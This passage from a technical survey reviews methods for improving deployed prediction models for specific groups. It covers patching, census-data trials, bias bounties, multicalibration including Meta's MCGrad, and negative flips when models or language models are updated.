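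In January 2026, Ardeshir and colleagues proved that about d/ε records are then enough, even for infinite classes of groups. For d = 20 and ε = 0.05 this is 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their method looks for one function that fits all the training labels and matches some model in H on each group. The set of such functions can be enormous. For example, if every person is a separate group and H contains only "always positive" and "always negative", every labeling that fits the training data qualifies. The guarantee still holds because it concerns the error within each group separately, and within a group the function matches a single model from H.

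Finding this function is NP-hard, even when there are few groups and it is easy to find a model that fits any one group's records. It is hard because the models chosen for overlapping groups must make the same predictions for everyone the groups share. Ardeshir and colleagues drop this requirement. They train one model per group on half of the data, then use the other half to learn how to weight the models. This runs quickly if there aren't too many groups.

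Tosh and Hsu had proposed a simpler method, an unweighted majority vote among the models for all the groups a person belongs to. In their December 2021 proof, they miscounted the possible voting rules as |G| × |H|. Each group can have any of the |H| models, so there are |H|^|G|. With the correct count, the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of groups instead of its logarithm. They also show that when the models aren't perfect, the vote can leave some group more than 25 percentage points worse off than under its best model.

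*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, March 2026) removed part of the remaining logarithmic factor. To predict for a new person, the method considers every labeling of that person and the training records that is consistent with a perfect model for each group. If both labels are possible for the new person, it uses a rule that settles all such cases together, so that no labeling leads to too many errors in any group.

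For a single group chosen without looking at the training data, the expected share of the population that is in the group and gets a wrong prediction is at most the VC dimension of H divided by n + 1. If that dimension is 10, 199 records bring this bound down to 5%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of groups. A guarantee for all groups at once contains an extra log n, which Bergam and colleagues prove is unavoidable in general. This is because the population may consist of many small separate groups, in which case the training data must include someone from nearly every group, and random sampling takes many records to reach the last few. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, since the number of labelings can double with each new record.

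Assuming that a perfect model exists is a strong assumption, because two people with the same recorded features often have different incomes or medical outcomes, and then no model can be right about both. Patching is mostly meant for such problems, where the relevant rates are d/ε² and d/ε³.

### Revising a deployed model

The methods that need the least data train a model once, for groups chosen beforehand. An operator of a deployed model also needs to add groups discovered later without raising the error of groups already identified.

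| Method | Growth in records needed | Computing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepend and TrainByOpt | d/ε³ | About 1/ε joint searches | A list |
| *Shaky Prepend* | 1/ε^2.5 | Tests pairs one by one | A list |
| Sleeping experts | 1/ε² | One weight for every pair | A random choice among models |
| Okoroafor's algorithm | d/ε² | About d²/ε⁴ joint searches | A random choice, or a fixed prediction after extra steps |
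| Weighted vote, if every group has a perfect model | d/ε | One training run per group | A vote |

The methods that output lists are the easiest to use for revisions. The argument that patches eventually run out holds for any starting model, so the operator can start the search from the deployed one. None of these methods includes repairs, but the operator can submit each pair the search finds to MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate, which checks the pair on a separate holdout set and repairs the model for earlier groups. A poor search may then miss good patches, but it doesn't weaken the protection of identified groups. The operator needs the larger amount of training data only to conclude that G and H contain no further patch worth making.

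Sleeping experts and Okoroafor's algorithm build a new model from scratch, and neither paper describes how to update it. But Okoroafor's theorem implies that the operator can protect earlier groups by adding every earlier version of the deployed model to H and every identified group to G before retraining. The new model then gives every identified group the same guarantee that repairs provide. Each added version raises the VC dimension of H by at most one.

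This approach has two drawbacks. Retraining can change anyone's prediction, while a patch changes predictions only in its own group and in any groups that need repair. The theorem also requires new records each time, because the earlier versions must not depend on the data used for retraining. In the example, each retraining takes 8,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. If groups are found one at a time and each requires retraining, 20 retrainings use 160,000 records, as many as TrainByOpt needs in total.

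## Trials on census data

The main published trials of patching all used data from the American Community Survey, a large public survey by the US Census Bureau. The survey records people's race, sex, age and disabilities, which makes groups easy to define. The trials were an experiment and a class exercise in 2022 and a student competition in 2023.

### Eleven groups in four states

For the 2022 experiment, Globus-Harris and colleagues took one prediction task from each of four states. They trained models on 80% of the records and kept 20% to check patches. The eleven groups were six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, so each person belonged to exactly three groups.

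| Task | Records | Smallest group | Its members in the held-out 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | 196,966 | Two or more races | About 166 |
| Income, Oregon | 21,918 | Black | About 62 |
| Health coverage, Texas | 98,927 | Two or more races | About 159 |
| Travel time, Florida | 88,070 | Two or more races | About 58 |

The starting model was a deliberately crude decision tree with a single split. For each group in turn, the program trained a tree of depth ten on the group's training records and accepted that tree as a patch if it lowered the group's error on the held-out records. After each patch, the program repaired the model for earlier groups whose error had risen.

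A patch qualified if it made any improvement, so the tolerance ε was effectively zero. With ε at 0.02, no patch for New Yorkers of two or more races could have qualified, because they make up only 0.4% of the records.

The researchers measured "test" error on the same 20% of records that the program used to decide on repairs. Whenever a group's error rose on those records, the program returned the group to an earlier version of the model, so in the published charts no group's test error ever rises after the program accepts its patch. The falling curves show that the software worked, but they are not independent evidence that the groups' errors would fall on new people. This matters most for small groups, because their error estimates are less precise. For example, an error rate of 25% among 62 Black residents of Oregon has a standard error of more than five percentage points.

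Nothing protected groups that the program had not yet reached, but the charts show that their errors mostly fell anyway, probably because the starting model was so poor. Native residents of Oregon were an exception, as their error rose when the program patched young people and then middle-aged people before reaching them. The held-out data included only about 110 Native residents, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but it illustrates that a group is protected only once it has its own patch.

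Repairs were common because a group with its own tree has fairly low error, which a later patch for an overlapping group can easily raise. On the New York task, repairs always sent young people back to the tree trained on young people, so that tree made all the predictions for them. Members of the other groups got their predictions from several trees.

### The order of the groups

Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the New York task twice, with the groups in a different order each time. The order affected which patches the program accepted. It accepted the patches for men and women in the first run but rejected them in the second. It accepted the patches for white, Asian and middle-aged people only in the second run.

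The published final overall error differs by only 0.04 percentage points between the two runs, but the difference is 6.5 points for Black residents and 4.5 points for middle-aged people. The held-out data included about 4,800 Black residents, so chance in the choice of records can't explain a difference of 6.5 points. The paper doesn't state which order was better for Black residents.

The overall figure is probably wrong. The three age groups cover everyone, so the overall difference must be the average of theirs, weighted by group size. Given the published group sizes and differences of 4.0, 4.5 and 3.0 points, it must be at least about 0.9 points, whichever run was better for each group. Even so, the difference for Black residents is much larger than the overall one.

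The guarantee does not prevent this, because it only compares each version of a model with earlier versions in the same run, and a different order produces different versions. An operator who can do several runs can use one to improve another. Black residents are 12.2% of the New York records, so giving them the predictions of the list with the lower error for them would reduce the other list's overall error by 0.122 × 6.5, or about 0.8 points. That patch would have met the experiment's rule for accepting patches.

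In 2024, Deng and Hsu compared Prepend with their own tree-building method for nested groups, using twelve census datasets and a separate test set. They tried four ways of nesting the groups, such as by race, then sex, then age. The comparison had no outside contributors. The tree was consistently at least as accurate as Prepend, and Deng and Hsu suggest that a tree suits nested groups better than a list whose order may be arbitrary.

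### Searching compared with naming the groups

Globus-Harris and colleagues also tested the classifier that can defer, which finds its own groups. They used 2016 income data from thirteen states and measured the final error on the same eleven demographic groups, which gave 143 state-group pairs. The search usually stopped after two to five rounds.

On average, adding the eleven groups in sequence gave an error 1.8 percentage points lower than the search did. The search did better on average for five groups: Black people, Native people, people of "some other race", women and young people. Globus-Harris and colleagues call the overall result a slight win for the sequential method.

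The search did fairly well given that it ran without a list of the groups used in the comparison. The sequential method trained a tree for each of those groups and, if the test data were again the held-out 20%, also chose its patches on the data used for the comparison. The average also gives a group of a few hundred people the same weight as all the women in a state. An operator can use both methods by having the program search first and then try the named groups.

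### A class of 83 students

In spring 2022, 83 students at the University of Pennsylvania tried patching in a course on ethical algorithm design that required only introductory programming. They worked in 36 teams, each with its own copy of a model and one of two census datasets. Nearly all of the most successful teams combined their own ideas about groups with automated tools. Many scanned the data column by column for values where the model did badly, then trained a new model on those records. Teams that relied on algorithms alone reduced error less.

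Globus-Harris and colleagues list the fifteen patches that one of the best teams used to lower overall error from 27.96% to 16.68%. The first two patches, one for men and one for women, lowered it to 16.98% and so account for about 97% of the improvement. Since these two patches cover everyone, the team had in effect replaced a weak model with two better ones.

The published error rates and group weights fit a holdout set of about 29,000 records, which gives these approximate counts for some of the patches:

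| Group | Members in the holdout set | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15,400 | 4,400 | 2,700 |
| Women | 14,000 | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| Self-employed, unincorporated business | 2,600 | 585 | 572 |
| Real estate brokers and sales agents | 241 | 76 | 70 |
| Accountants with a 40-hour week | 222 | 64 | 62 |
| Group found by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 25 | 14 | 8 |

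The improvements for men and women are real. Each is more than twelve standard errors above zero, even on the most cautious assumption about how many predictions changed. But the accountants' patch removed only two errors, and a useless patch that changed a few predictions at random would remove two or more at least a quarter of the time. The students also saw the holdout error of every proposal, even rejected ones, so they could keep trying until one passed. The exercise had no separate test set to check how many of the thirteen small gains were real.

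The holdout theorem requires too much data to certify any of these patches. The largest of the thirteen later gains was about 0.0004, and certifying a gain that small would take roughly two trillion records. A simple significance test supports the first two patches, but even that test gives little evidence for most of the later ones.

A high gain from a patch does not mean that the group was badly served. The third patch covered non-white people aged 17 to 24, whose error rate was already only 4.5%. Real estate agents still had an error rate of 29% after their patch, well above the average. Either their incomes are hard to predict from these features or nobody found the right model.

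### The 2023 competition

*Diversified Ensembling*, by Globus-Harris and colleagues, describes a competition that was the first trial in which many teams patched one shared model. It lasted slightly over a month and involved 139 students in 45 teams (the paper gives 46 in some places). The students predicted the incomes of people in southern US states who earned up to $100,000 a year. The organisers gave them 70% of the 485,906 records for training, used 15% as validation data to decide which patches to accept, and kept the last 15% as a test set.

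Each submission went to the shared model and to the team's own model. The shared model, trained by the course staff, started out fairly accurate, while the team's own model started with little more than a prediction of the average income. Grades depended partly on the team's own model, and improvements to the shared model earned extra credit.

The teams made 6,914 submissions. The shared model accepted 20 of them, from eleven teams, though Globus-Harris and colleagues give the number as 19 in some places. They report the final errors of the shared model and the ten best teams' models. The table shows four of these models.

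| Model | Updates | Validation error | Test error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 20 | 16,900.12 | 17,010.49 | 110 |
| Team 21, best team | 18 | 16,948.26 | 17,012.32 | 64 |
| Team 14, second | 11 | 16,977.12 | 17,028.13 | 51 |
| Team 10, fifth | 6 | 16,997.82 | 17,038.68 | 41 |

The paper calls these figures squared errors, but they are almost certainly root-mean-square errors in dollars. A mean squared error of 17,010 would mean a typical error of about $130, which is implausible for predictions of annual income. The students' instructions also give the loss as root mean squared error. This affects the theory because a root-mean-square error isn't an average over people. A patch that lowers it for a group still lowers it overall, but the overall reduction no longer equals the group weight times the group's improvement.

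The shared model beat the best team by $1.83, or about 0.01%. That margin is too small to show that pooling the teams' work helped. If two models' predictions typically differ by $1,000, random variation in which 73,000 people are in the test set shifts the gap between the models' errors by about $4. The shared model also had a better starting point than the teams' models.

The shared model led Team 21 by $48 on the validation data, but almost all of that lead disappeared on the new people in the test set. Every model did worse on the test set, probably in part because its people were harder to predict. But the shared model's error rose by $110, compared with an average of $67 for the ten best teams. The most likely reason is overfitting to the validation data, since the shared model kept the best of thousands of submissions checked on the same records. The true difference may be smaller,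 because the teams were ranked by test error, which favours those with a small rise.

Each of Team 10's six successful updates replaced its whole model, as in an ordinary machine learning contest, yet the team finished within $27 of the best team. Updating models for specific groups brought only a modest advantage on this task.

Unlike the 2022 experiment, the competition provided an independent check. Globus-Harris and colleagues used a separate test set to plot the shared model's error on each accepted group. For 18 of the 20 groups, the error largely did not rise after the group's patch, as promised. It rose slightly for the first group, which made up less than 1% of the data, and more clearly for the twentieth, which made up less than 0.1%, or at most about 73 people in the test set. No other team's patch came after the twentieth, so its own patch probably caused the rise, by lowering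 the error for the group's members in the validation data but raising it for those in the test data.

### Manual and automated proposals

Proposals with hand-chosen groups were accepted 25.8% of the time, compared with 13.6% for automated proposals. These rates exclude Team 7, which made 3,137 submissions by brute force. They also appear to describe mainly the teams' own models, because they imply about 870 acceptances among the remaining 3,777 submissions, close to the 896 updates that the teams' models received in total. Improving a model that predicts roughly the average income is easy. Only about 0.3% of all submissions were accepted for the shared model, and three of its 19 classified patches were automated.

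Teams chose which method to use and when, so the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. But its result agrees with that of the 2022 class, and both suggest that people who know something about the data can find groups that simple search tools miss.

That knowledge also misled some teams, many of which chose women or Black people because they expected these groups to have lower pay. But a model trained on everyone can learn a large pay gap from the data and predict it correctly, so low pay doesn't imply high error. Other teams apparently didn't check who was in their groups. All 95 submissions that used the hearing-loss feature selected people *without* hearing loss, about 98% of the population. The census codes a disability as 1 and its absence as 2, which the students may have misread. Another 42 submissions used complicated conditions that included everyone. A submission form that displayed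 the group's size and a few sample members would catch many of these mistakes.

### Running a programme with outside contributors

The twentieth group's result suggests requiring a minimum number of validation cases in each group as well as a minimum gain, because a few dozen people are too few to reliably show a small improvement.

If payments are proportional to the gain, the starting model's error limits their total. At $1,000 per percentage point, the student team with fifteen patches would have earned $11,280, and no set of patches to that model could have cost more than $27,960. The limit is exact only if the operator measures every gain on the same records, so an operator who replaces the holdout set should budget slightly more.

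A fixed fee per patch also caps the total cost, because the number of patches is limited, but it rewards people for splitting their work. With a fee of $500 and a tolerance of 0.02, someone who found a gain of 0.08 could earn $2,000 by dividing it into four patches. Paying by gain removes this incentive because splitting a gain doesn't change the total payment.

However, payment by gain offers little to people who arrive late or work on small groups. The student team's first two patches would have earned $10,980, and the other thirteen about $300 combined. In the competition, one team made the first seven updates to the shared model. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest increasing the reward per unit of gain as the competition goes on. The operator should cap the increase to limit the total cost. Even with a cap, some people may hold back good patches until the reward rises.

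Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, report a similar objection to Twitter's 2021 bounty. Its scoring gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged work on small groups such as transgender people. An operator could set aside a separate, fixed budget for such groups and pay according to the improvement within each group.

Submission limits are also needed for practical reasons. Team 7's automated submissions accidentally overloaded the server, and other teams had to wait in a long queue. The organisers recommend a daily and an overall limit for each team, which would also encourage people to check their proposals before sending them.

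Running outsiders' code is still risky even with the isolated containers and file scans the organisers used. They stored models in a format that can contain executable instructions, and their scan looked for known warning signs, so it could miss a well-hidden attack. The containers protected the host computer but not the competition's own files. The organisers relied partly on knowing who the students were and being able to lower their grades. For a public programme, they suggest a legal agreement with each participant.

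An accepted patch runs on real cases as part of the deployed model. A hostile proposer could submit a model that predicts well for almost everyone but fails on a rare combination of features that never occurs in the holdout set. Checking average error won't reveal the failure. The operator can reduce the risk by accepting only simple, readable models, or by asking for the training method and retraining the model on trusted data.

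### Existing bias bounties

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programmes, all run by US organisations.

| Organiser | First held | What participants submitted | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Reports, with code, of harm from an image-cropping tool | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit | 2022 | Models that label artificial faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 |
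| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Biased answers from a language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a security company | 2024 | Biased answers from clients' language models | Depends on severity |
| Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | 2024 | Prompts, data, models or essays, depending on the contest | About $10,000 per contest |

As Kucenko and colleagues describe them, none of the five automatically adds successful submissions to a deployed model. Judges or staff assessed some entries, and others received a score for accuracy. Some participants built models, but only as contest entries. The survey mentions automatic patching only in its review of academic research.

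Twitter was the only company that had held a bounty on its own AI tool, and it had already withdrawn part of that tool. Kucenko and colleagues list several reasons why companies might hesitate, including bad publicity, the work of checking claims and the possibility of having to rebuild the system after a serious finding. Automatic checks would reduce the work of checking claims but wouldn't address the other two concerns.

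Patching could also make it harder for affected people to take part. Most of the winners Kucenko and colleagues could identify had technical backgrounds, even though most of the programmes were open to the public, and they recommend lowering the technical requirements. A patching programme raises them, because participants must supply a working function that identifies the group and a model that performs better on it. Letting people report problems in plain language and paying engineers to turn the reports into patches would help.

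A more recent bounty, Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026), automated the measurement of bias. It offered $10,000 for work on gaps in map coverage, closing October 31. According to Zindi, every submission receives a leaderboard score and a bias scorecard that compares, for example, rural with urban areas and tribal with non-tribal ones. Humane Intelligence, which built the scoring software, plans to make it available for other contests on the platform. Such scorecards could help people find groups to patch, but the announcement doesn't mention adding the winning work to a deployed model.

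## Patches that adjust scores instead of replacing predictions

Many models output a probability, such as a 30% chance that a borrower will default. An operator can patch such a model without finding a better one, by raising or lowering the scores of a group whose scores are too low or too high on average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method several years before the list-shaped patches.

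### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A model f is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of the outcome, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.30 have the outcome. A model can be calibrated overall while its scores are too low for one group and too high for another. Two stricter conditions must hold for every group g in a fixed collection. Let y be 1 for a person who has the outcome and 0 otherwise.

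- Multiaccuracy: the average of f(x) − y over the members of g is at most α in size.
- Multicalibration: the same is true among the members of g with any given score v, leaving aside scores that very few members have.

Multiaccuracy is fairly weak. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of the outcome, and the model gives half the group a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The average score is right, although every individual score is off by 0.5. Multicalibration rules this out, but how much it guarantees depends on the collection of groups. If half of a group will certainly repay a loan and the other half certainly won't, a score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on the group. The model has to tell the two halves apart only if the certain repayers are added to the collection as their own group.

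### Shifting the scores

The operator looks for a group and a score v such that the members with that score have an outcome rate of v + α, where α may be negative. The operator then changes their scores to v + α and repeats the search.

Let μ be the share of the population whose scores change. For each of these people, the squared error goes from (y − v)² to (y − v − α)², a fall of 2α(y − v) − α². The average of y − v among them is α, so their average fall is 2α² − α² = α². Nobody else's score changes, so the average squared error over the whole population falls by exactly μα².

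For example, suppose 10% of the population are members of a group with a score of 0.30, and their actual rate is 0.45. Raising their scores to 0.45 cuts squared error by 0.10 × 0.15² = 0.00225. The operator has to estimate the rate from data. If the estimate is off by e, squared error falls by μ(α² − e²), where μ is the group's share of the population and α is the original discrepancy, so the shift still helps as long as e is smaller than α.

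A score shift is a special case of an ordinary patch. The features determine both g(x) and f(x), so the people who get new scores form a group, and the better model for them is f + α. With squared error as the loss, the gain is μα². The argument that limits the number of patches also limits the number of shifts.

Suppose the squared error starts at 0.15, every group is at least 10% of the population, and the operator corrects only discrepancies above 0.05. For multiaccuracy, each shift moves a whole group's scores and lowers the error by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025, so there can be at most 600 shifts. For multicalibration, the operator might divide the scores into 20 levels and ignore any level with less than 1/400 of the group's members. A single shift may then lower the error by as little as 0.000000625, which allows up to 240,000 shifts.

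### Harm to overlapping groups

Like a list-shaped patch, a shift can harm an overlapping group. Suppose 30% of the people whose scores rose from 0.30 to 0.45 belong to a second group, and the true rate among that 30% is 0.25. Their scores were 0.05 too high before the shift and are 0.20 too high after it. The other 70% have a true rate of about 0.536, so their scores go from 0.236 too low to 0.086 too low, which is why squared error falls overall.

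If the second group is in the collection, the search can find this new discrepancy. In the table, we assume that no other member of either group has a score of 0.45.

| Step | Score of the 3% in both groups (rate 0.25) | Score of the other 7% (rate 0.536) | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Raise the first group's scores | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00225 |
| Lower the second group's scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.00120 |
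| Raise the first group's remaining scores | 0.25 | 0.536 | 0.00051 |

But the search finds only harm that shows up as a calibration error. Suppose half of a group's members have a score and a rate of 0.2, and the other half have a score and a rate of 0.4. Shifts made for two other groups then move all of these scores to 0.3. The group's average rate is also 0.3, so it is still calibrated. But the model no longer separates higher-risk members from lower-risk ones, and the group's squared error has risen by 0.01.

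The published methods don't fully prevent a group from losing accuracy during patching. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee that the final model is calibrated on every group in the collection. They also prove that a multicalibrated model can have an overall squared error within 6α of the best model in any chosen set. Neither result limits how much accuracy a single group can lose as the model is patched.

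Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, come closer with a property they call "do no harm". If the original model has a low error rate on a group that their search procedure can identify, the final model's error rate on that group can't be much higher. To achieve this, the procedure also searches separately among the people for whom the original model predicted "yes" and those for whom it predicted "no". However, the guarantee is always relative to the original model, so a group that started with a high error rate and improved after a few shifts may not keep the improvement.

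Neither method includes repairs, but repairs would work here because squared error is an average over people. A repair, which sends a group back to an earlier version of the model, may disturb the calibration of other groups and lead to more shifts. The process still ends, because each shift or repair lowers overall squared error by at least some minimum amount. When it ends, the model is multicalibrated, and identified groups have the same protection as under list-shaped patching, measured in squared error.

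The difficulty is that the gains are very small. If the group in the last example makes up 10% of the population, sending it back gains only 0.001. An operator with a tolerance of 0.02 would ignore a change that small, and would also have rejected the original shift from 0.30 to 0.45. Under the holdout bound for patches, lowering the tolerance to 0.001 would require at least 8,000 times as much data.

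### Reliable probabilities or low error

Score shifts are meant to produce probabilities that match observed rates, while list-shaped patches are meant to bring the error on each group close to that of the best model for that group. *Shaky Prepend* notes that these goals are generally not equivalent. If 90% of a group have the outcome and no feature separates the other 10%, "always positive" has the lowest possible error rate, but a score of 1 is too high by 0.1. A lender who used this risk score to set interest rates would charge the group too much. Conversely, giving every member of a group the group's average rate is calibrated on that group, even if a better model could predict nearly every case correctly.

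Multicalibration does imply low error if the collection of groups is rich enough. Suppose that for every group g and reference model h, the collection includes the members of g for whom h predicts "yes" as one group and those for whom it predicts "no" as another. If the model is perfectly multicalibrated, the true answer is "yes" for 70% of the members of g with a score of 0.7, whichever prediction h makes. So h is wrong about 30% of those for whom it predicts "yes" and 70% of the others, and can't do better than predicting "yes" for all of them, which is wrong 30% of the time. The same argument works at every score, so rounding the scores to "yes" or "no" gives an error rate on g no higher than h's. If the true rates differ from the scores by up to α, the rounded model's error rate on g exceeds h's by at most 2α.

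Multiaccuracy alone gives a much weaker result. Kim and colleagues showed that it can limit the error rate on a group if some test in the collection closely matches the true labels there. Tosh and Hsu used this to show that, in multi-group learning where the features fully determine the labels, the model's error rate on g is at most four times that of the best reference model, plus 2α/μ(g). If the best model has 2% error, the first term is 8%. If it has 12.5% error, the first term is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. For comparison, the student team with fifteen patches still had an overall error above 12.5%.

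Tosh and Hsu also show that part of this weakness is unavoidable. In their example, everyone in the group has the outcome, and the reference model is wrong about, say, 10% of them. A second model scores those people and another 10% as 0 and everyone else as 1. The multiaccuracy test counts score errors as positive where the reference model predicts "yes" and negative where it predicts "no", so the two sets of errors cancel. The second model therefore passes the test perfectly, even though its error is twice the reference model's. A calibration check would catch the problem because everyone with a score of 0 has the outcome.

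Ordinary patching can also calibrate a model if the loss is squared error and the possible patches include score shifts. Once no patch has a gain above ε, any remaining discrepancy on a group that makes up a share μ of the population is at most √(ε/μ). If ε is 0.001, this limit is 0.1 for a group that makes up 10% of the population.

Multicalibration requires more data than multiaccuracy, partly because changing the scores changes which people share a score, so each check depends on the results of earlier ones. For 20 groups that each make up at least 10% of the population and α = 0.05, the formulas of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give about 12,000 records for multiaccuracy and more than a billion for multicalibration, ignoring constants. Later methods require far fewer. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the smallest possible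 number of records grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed calibration error, and that the number required by standard methods that correct scores step by step grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴.

### Does it help a model that is already well trained?

Adjusting scores uses labelled data that could have gone into training the model. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is worthwhile by running two families of multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. For each dataset, they measured the highest calibration error among 10 to 20 overlapping groups.

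The table gives some of their results on a US survey of medical expenditure. It compares the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with isotonic regression, a standard method that fits one rising curve from old scores to new ones and ignores groups.

| Starting model | Worst group's calibration error | After multicalibration | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
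| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Models with well-calibrated scores gained nothing, while the others improved a lot. But the multicalibration column is suspiciously uniform. Final accuracy is also 83.5% in every row, barely above the roughly 83% from always predicting the more common outcome. The researchers chose the best setting from a range that included giving all the training data to the multicalibration algorithm. They probably chose that setting here, in which case the starting models did not affect the result.

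On four of the five tabular datasets, multicalibration made little or no difference for neural networks. On the fifth, which covers mortgage applications, it lowered the worst group's calibration error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The setting that gave the neural network its best calibration also lowered its accuracy by about 2%.

Results were better for images and text, where the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues helped in five of six cases. The largest improvement was for an image model that detects cancer in tissue samples, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that detects toxic comments, the algorithm lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032.

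Theoretical work suggests that good training might be enough. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) links the lowest possible loss for a network of a given size to multicalibration on groups that smaller networks can pick out. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the result doesn't specify how much smaller those networks are, so an operator can't use it to decide which groups are safe.

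### MCGrad at Meta

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report much better results from a system that Meta uses on hundreds of models to make over a million predictions per second. The operator names the features that matter, such as age and country, but doesn't have to define groups, which many of Meta's engineers found hard. MCGrad trains a set of small decision trees to correct the model, with the model's score as an extra feature. Because the trees can split people by score as well as by the other features, they can find where the scores are off. A correction in one place can make the scores worse in another, so MCGrad runs again on the corrected scores. It stops when another round would raise the overall loss on validation data, and keeps the original model if the first round doesn't help.

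Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analysed this kind of procedure and found that the final model is multiaccurate if the added model can shift the scores of any group in the collection. If the added model can also limit the shift to people whose scores fall in a narrow range, the final model is multicalibrated after a final rounding of the scores.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Tax and colleagues argue that this contradicts Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because MCGrad helped much less on some smaller datasets. Its improvement was 2.8% on the medical survey (11,079 records) and 4% on a credit dataset (30,000 records), compared with 93% on an employment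 dataset (3.2 million records). The starting model was always a logistic regression, so some of the benefit may come from adding a more flexible model.

The production results are a stronger test. On one of Meta's platforms, the existing models were already boosted decision trees with a standard calibration step. In live comparisons, MCGrad did significantly better than that step on 24 of 27 models. For the three models with published figures, squared error fell by 0.45%, 1.56% and 7.24%.

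On a second platform, MCGrad improved log loss, which penalises confident wrong scores heavily, for 88.7% of 120 models in one period and 80.3% of 65 models in another. The median reductions were 1.39% and 0.86%. But in the second period, the worst-affected tenth of models had log loss at least 1.75% higher and overall calibration error at least 26% higher. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and attributed the problems mostly to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations. They also warn that the safeguard may fail when the population changes after deployment.

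All the published production figures are averages over everyone a model serves. MCGrad's stopping rule also depends only on overall loss, so a round that helps most people can go ahead even if it worsens the scores of a group that an earlier round had corrected.

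## When the whole model is replaced: testing that no group got worse

A patch changes predictions only inside its own group, but most updates have no such limit. When developers retrain the model on newer data, fine-tune it or switch to another supplier's model, anyone's prediction may change. None of these methods protects the groups that the old model served well. The operator can only find out whether a group got worse by running both models on the same cases.

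### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in a group's error rate is the share of members with negative flips minus the share with positive flips, so the rate can fall even when many members have negative flips. Suppose the old model is wrong about 300 of a group's 1,000 members, and the new model corrects 200 of those errors but makes 150 new ones. The group's error rate falls from 30% to 25%, but 150 of the 700 people who had correct predictions no longer do.

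Flips on this scale are common when developers update language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Here are some of their counts:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's correct answers | Number the new model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
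| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (25%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | GSM8K (school maths) | +12.7 | 559 | 132 (24%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MBPP (programming) | +8.5 | 248 | 29 (12%) |

The test in the first row had 3,000 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about 63 more correct answers. Qwen3 correctly answered roughly 428 questions that Qwen2.5 got wrong, and missed 365 that Qwen2.5 got right. Some of those 365 were probably lucky guesses, since Qwen2.5 got only about 41% of the questions right and both models had to answer without reasoning first. On school maths, where Qwen2.5 was right far more often, Qwen3 missed only 3% of the questions Qwen2.5 got right.

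A patch can also cause negative flips, but only inside its group, where h may be wrong about some members the old model got right.

### Training for fewer flips

Developers can train a new model to keep more of the old one's correct predictions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that have to learn new categories. The old model covered 500 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the new model covered all 1,000. With ordinary training, error on the original categories rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.15% of the test images in those categories were negative flips.

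The method gives the new categories a fixed bonus during training. To classify an image from an old category correctly, the model must overcome this bonus, so it learns to separate the old categories by a wider margin. Developers remove the bonus when they deploy the model. Because the bonus alone makes the model worse at the new categories, they also train it to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new model, especially on images those models get right.

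The method cut negative flips to 6.09% of images and left overall error almost unchanged, at 32.8% instead of 32.9%. A variant reached 6.02%, but its overall error rose to 34.1%. Part of the method's reduction in flips comes from its lower error on the old categories. If the two models' errors were unrelated, their error rates would produce flips on about 18% of images, and the method produced a third of that number. Ordinary training produced 43% of the number expected from its own error rates, so the method does more than lower the error.

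Even so, about one image in sixteen flipped. The method offers no guarantee for any group, and the remaining flips could be concentrated in a few categories or kinds of people, so an operator who trains a model this way still has to test it.

### Predicting flips

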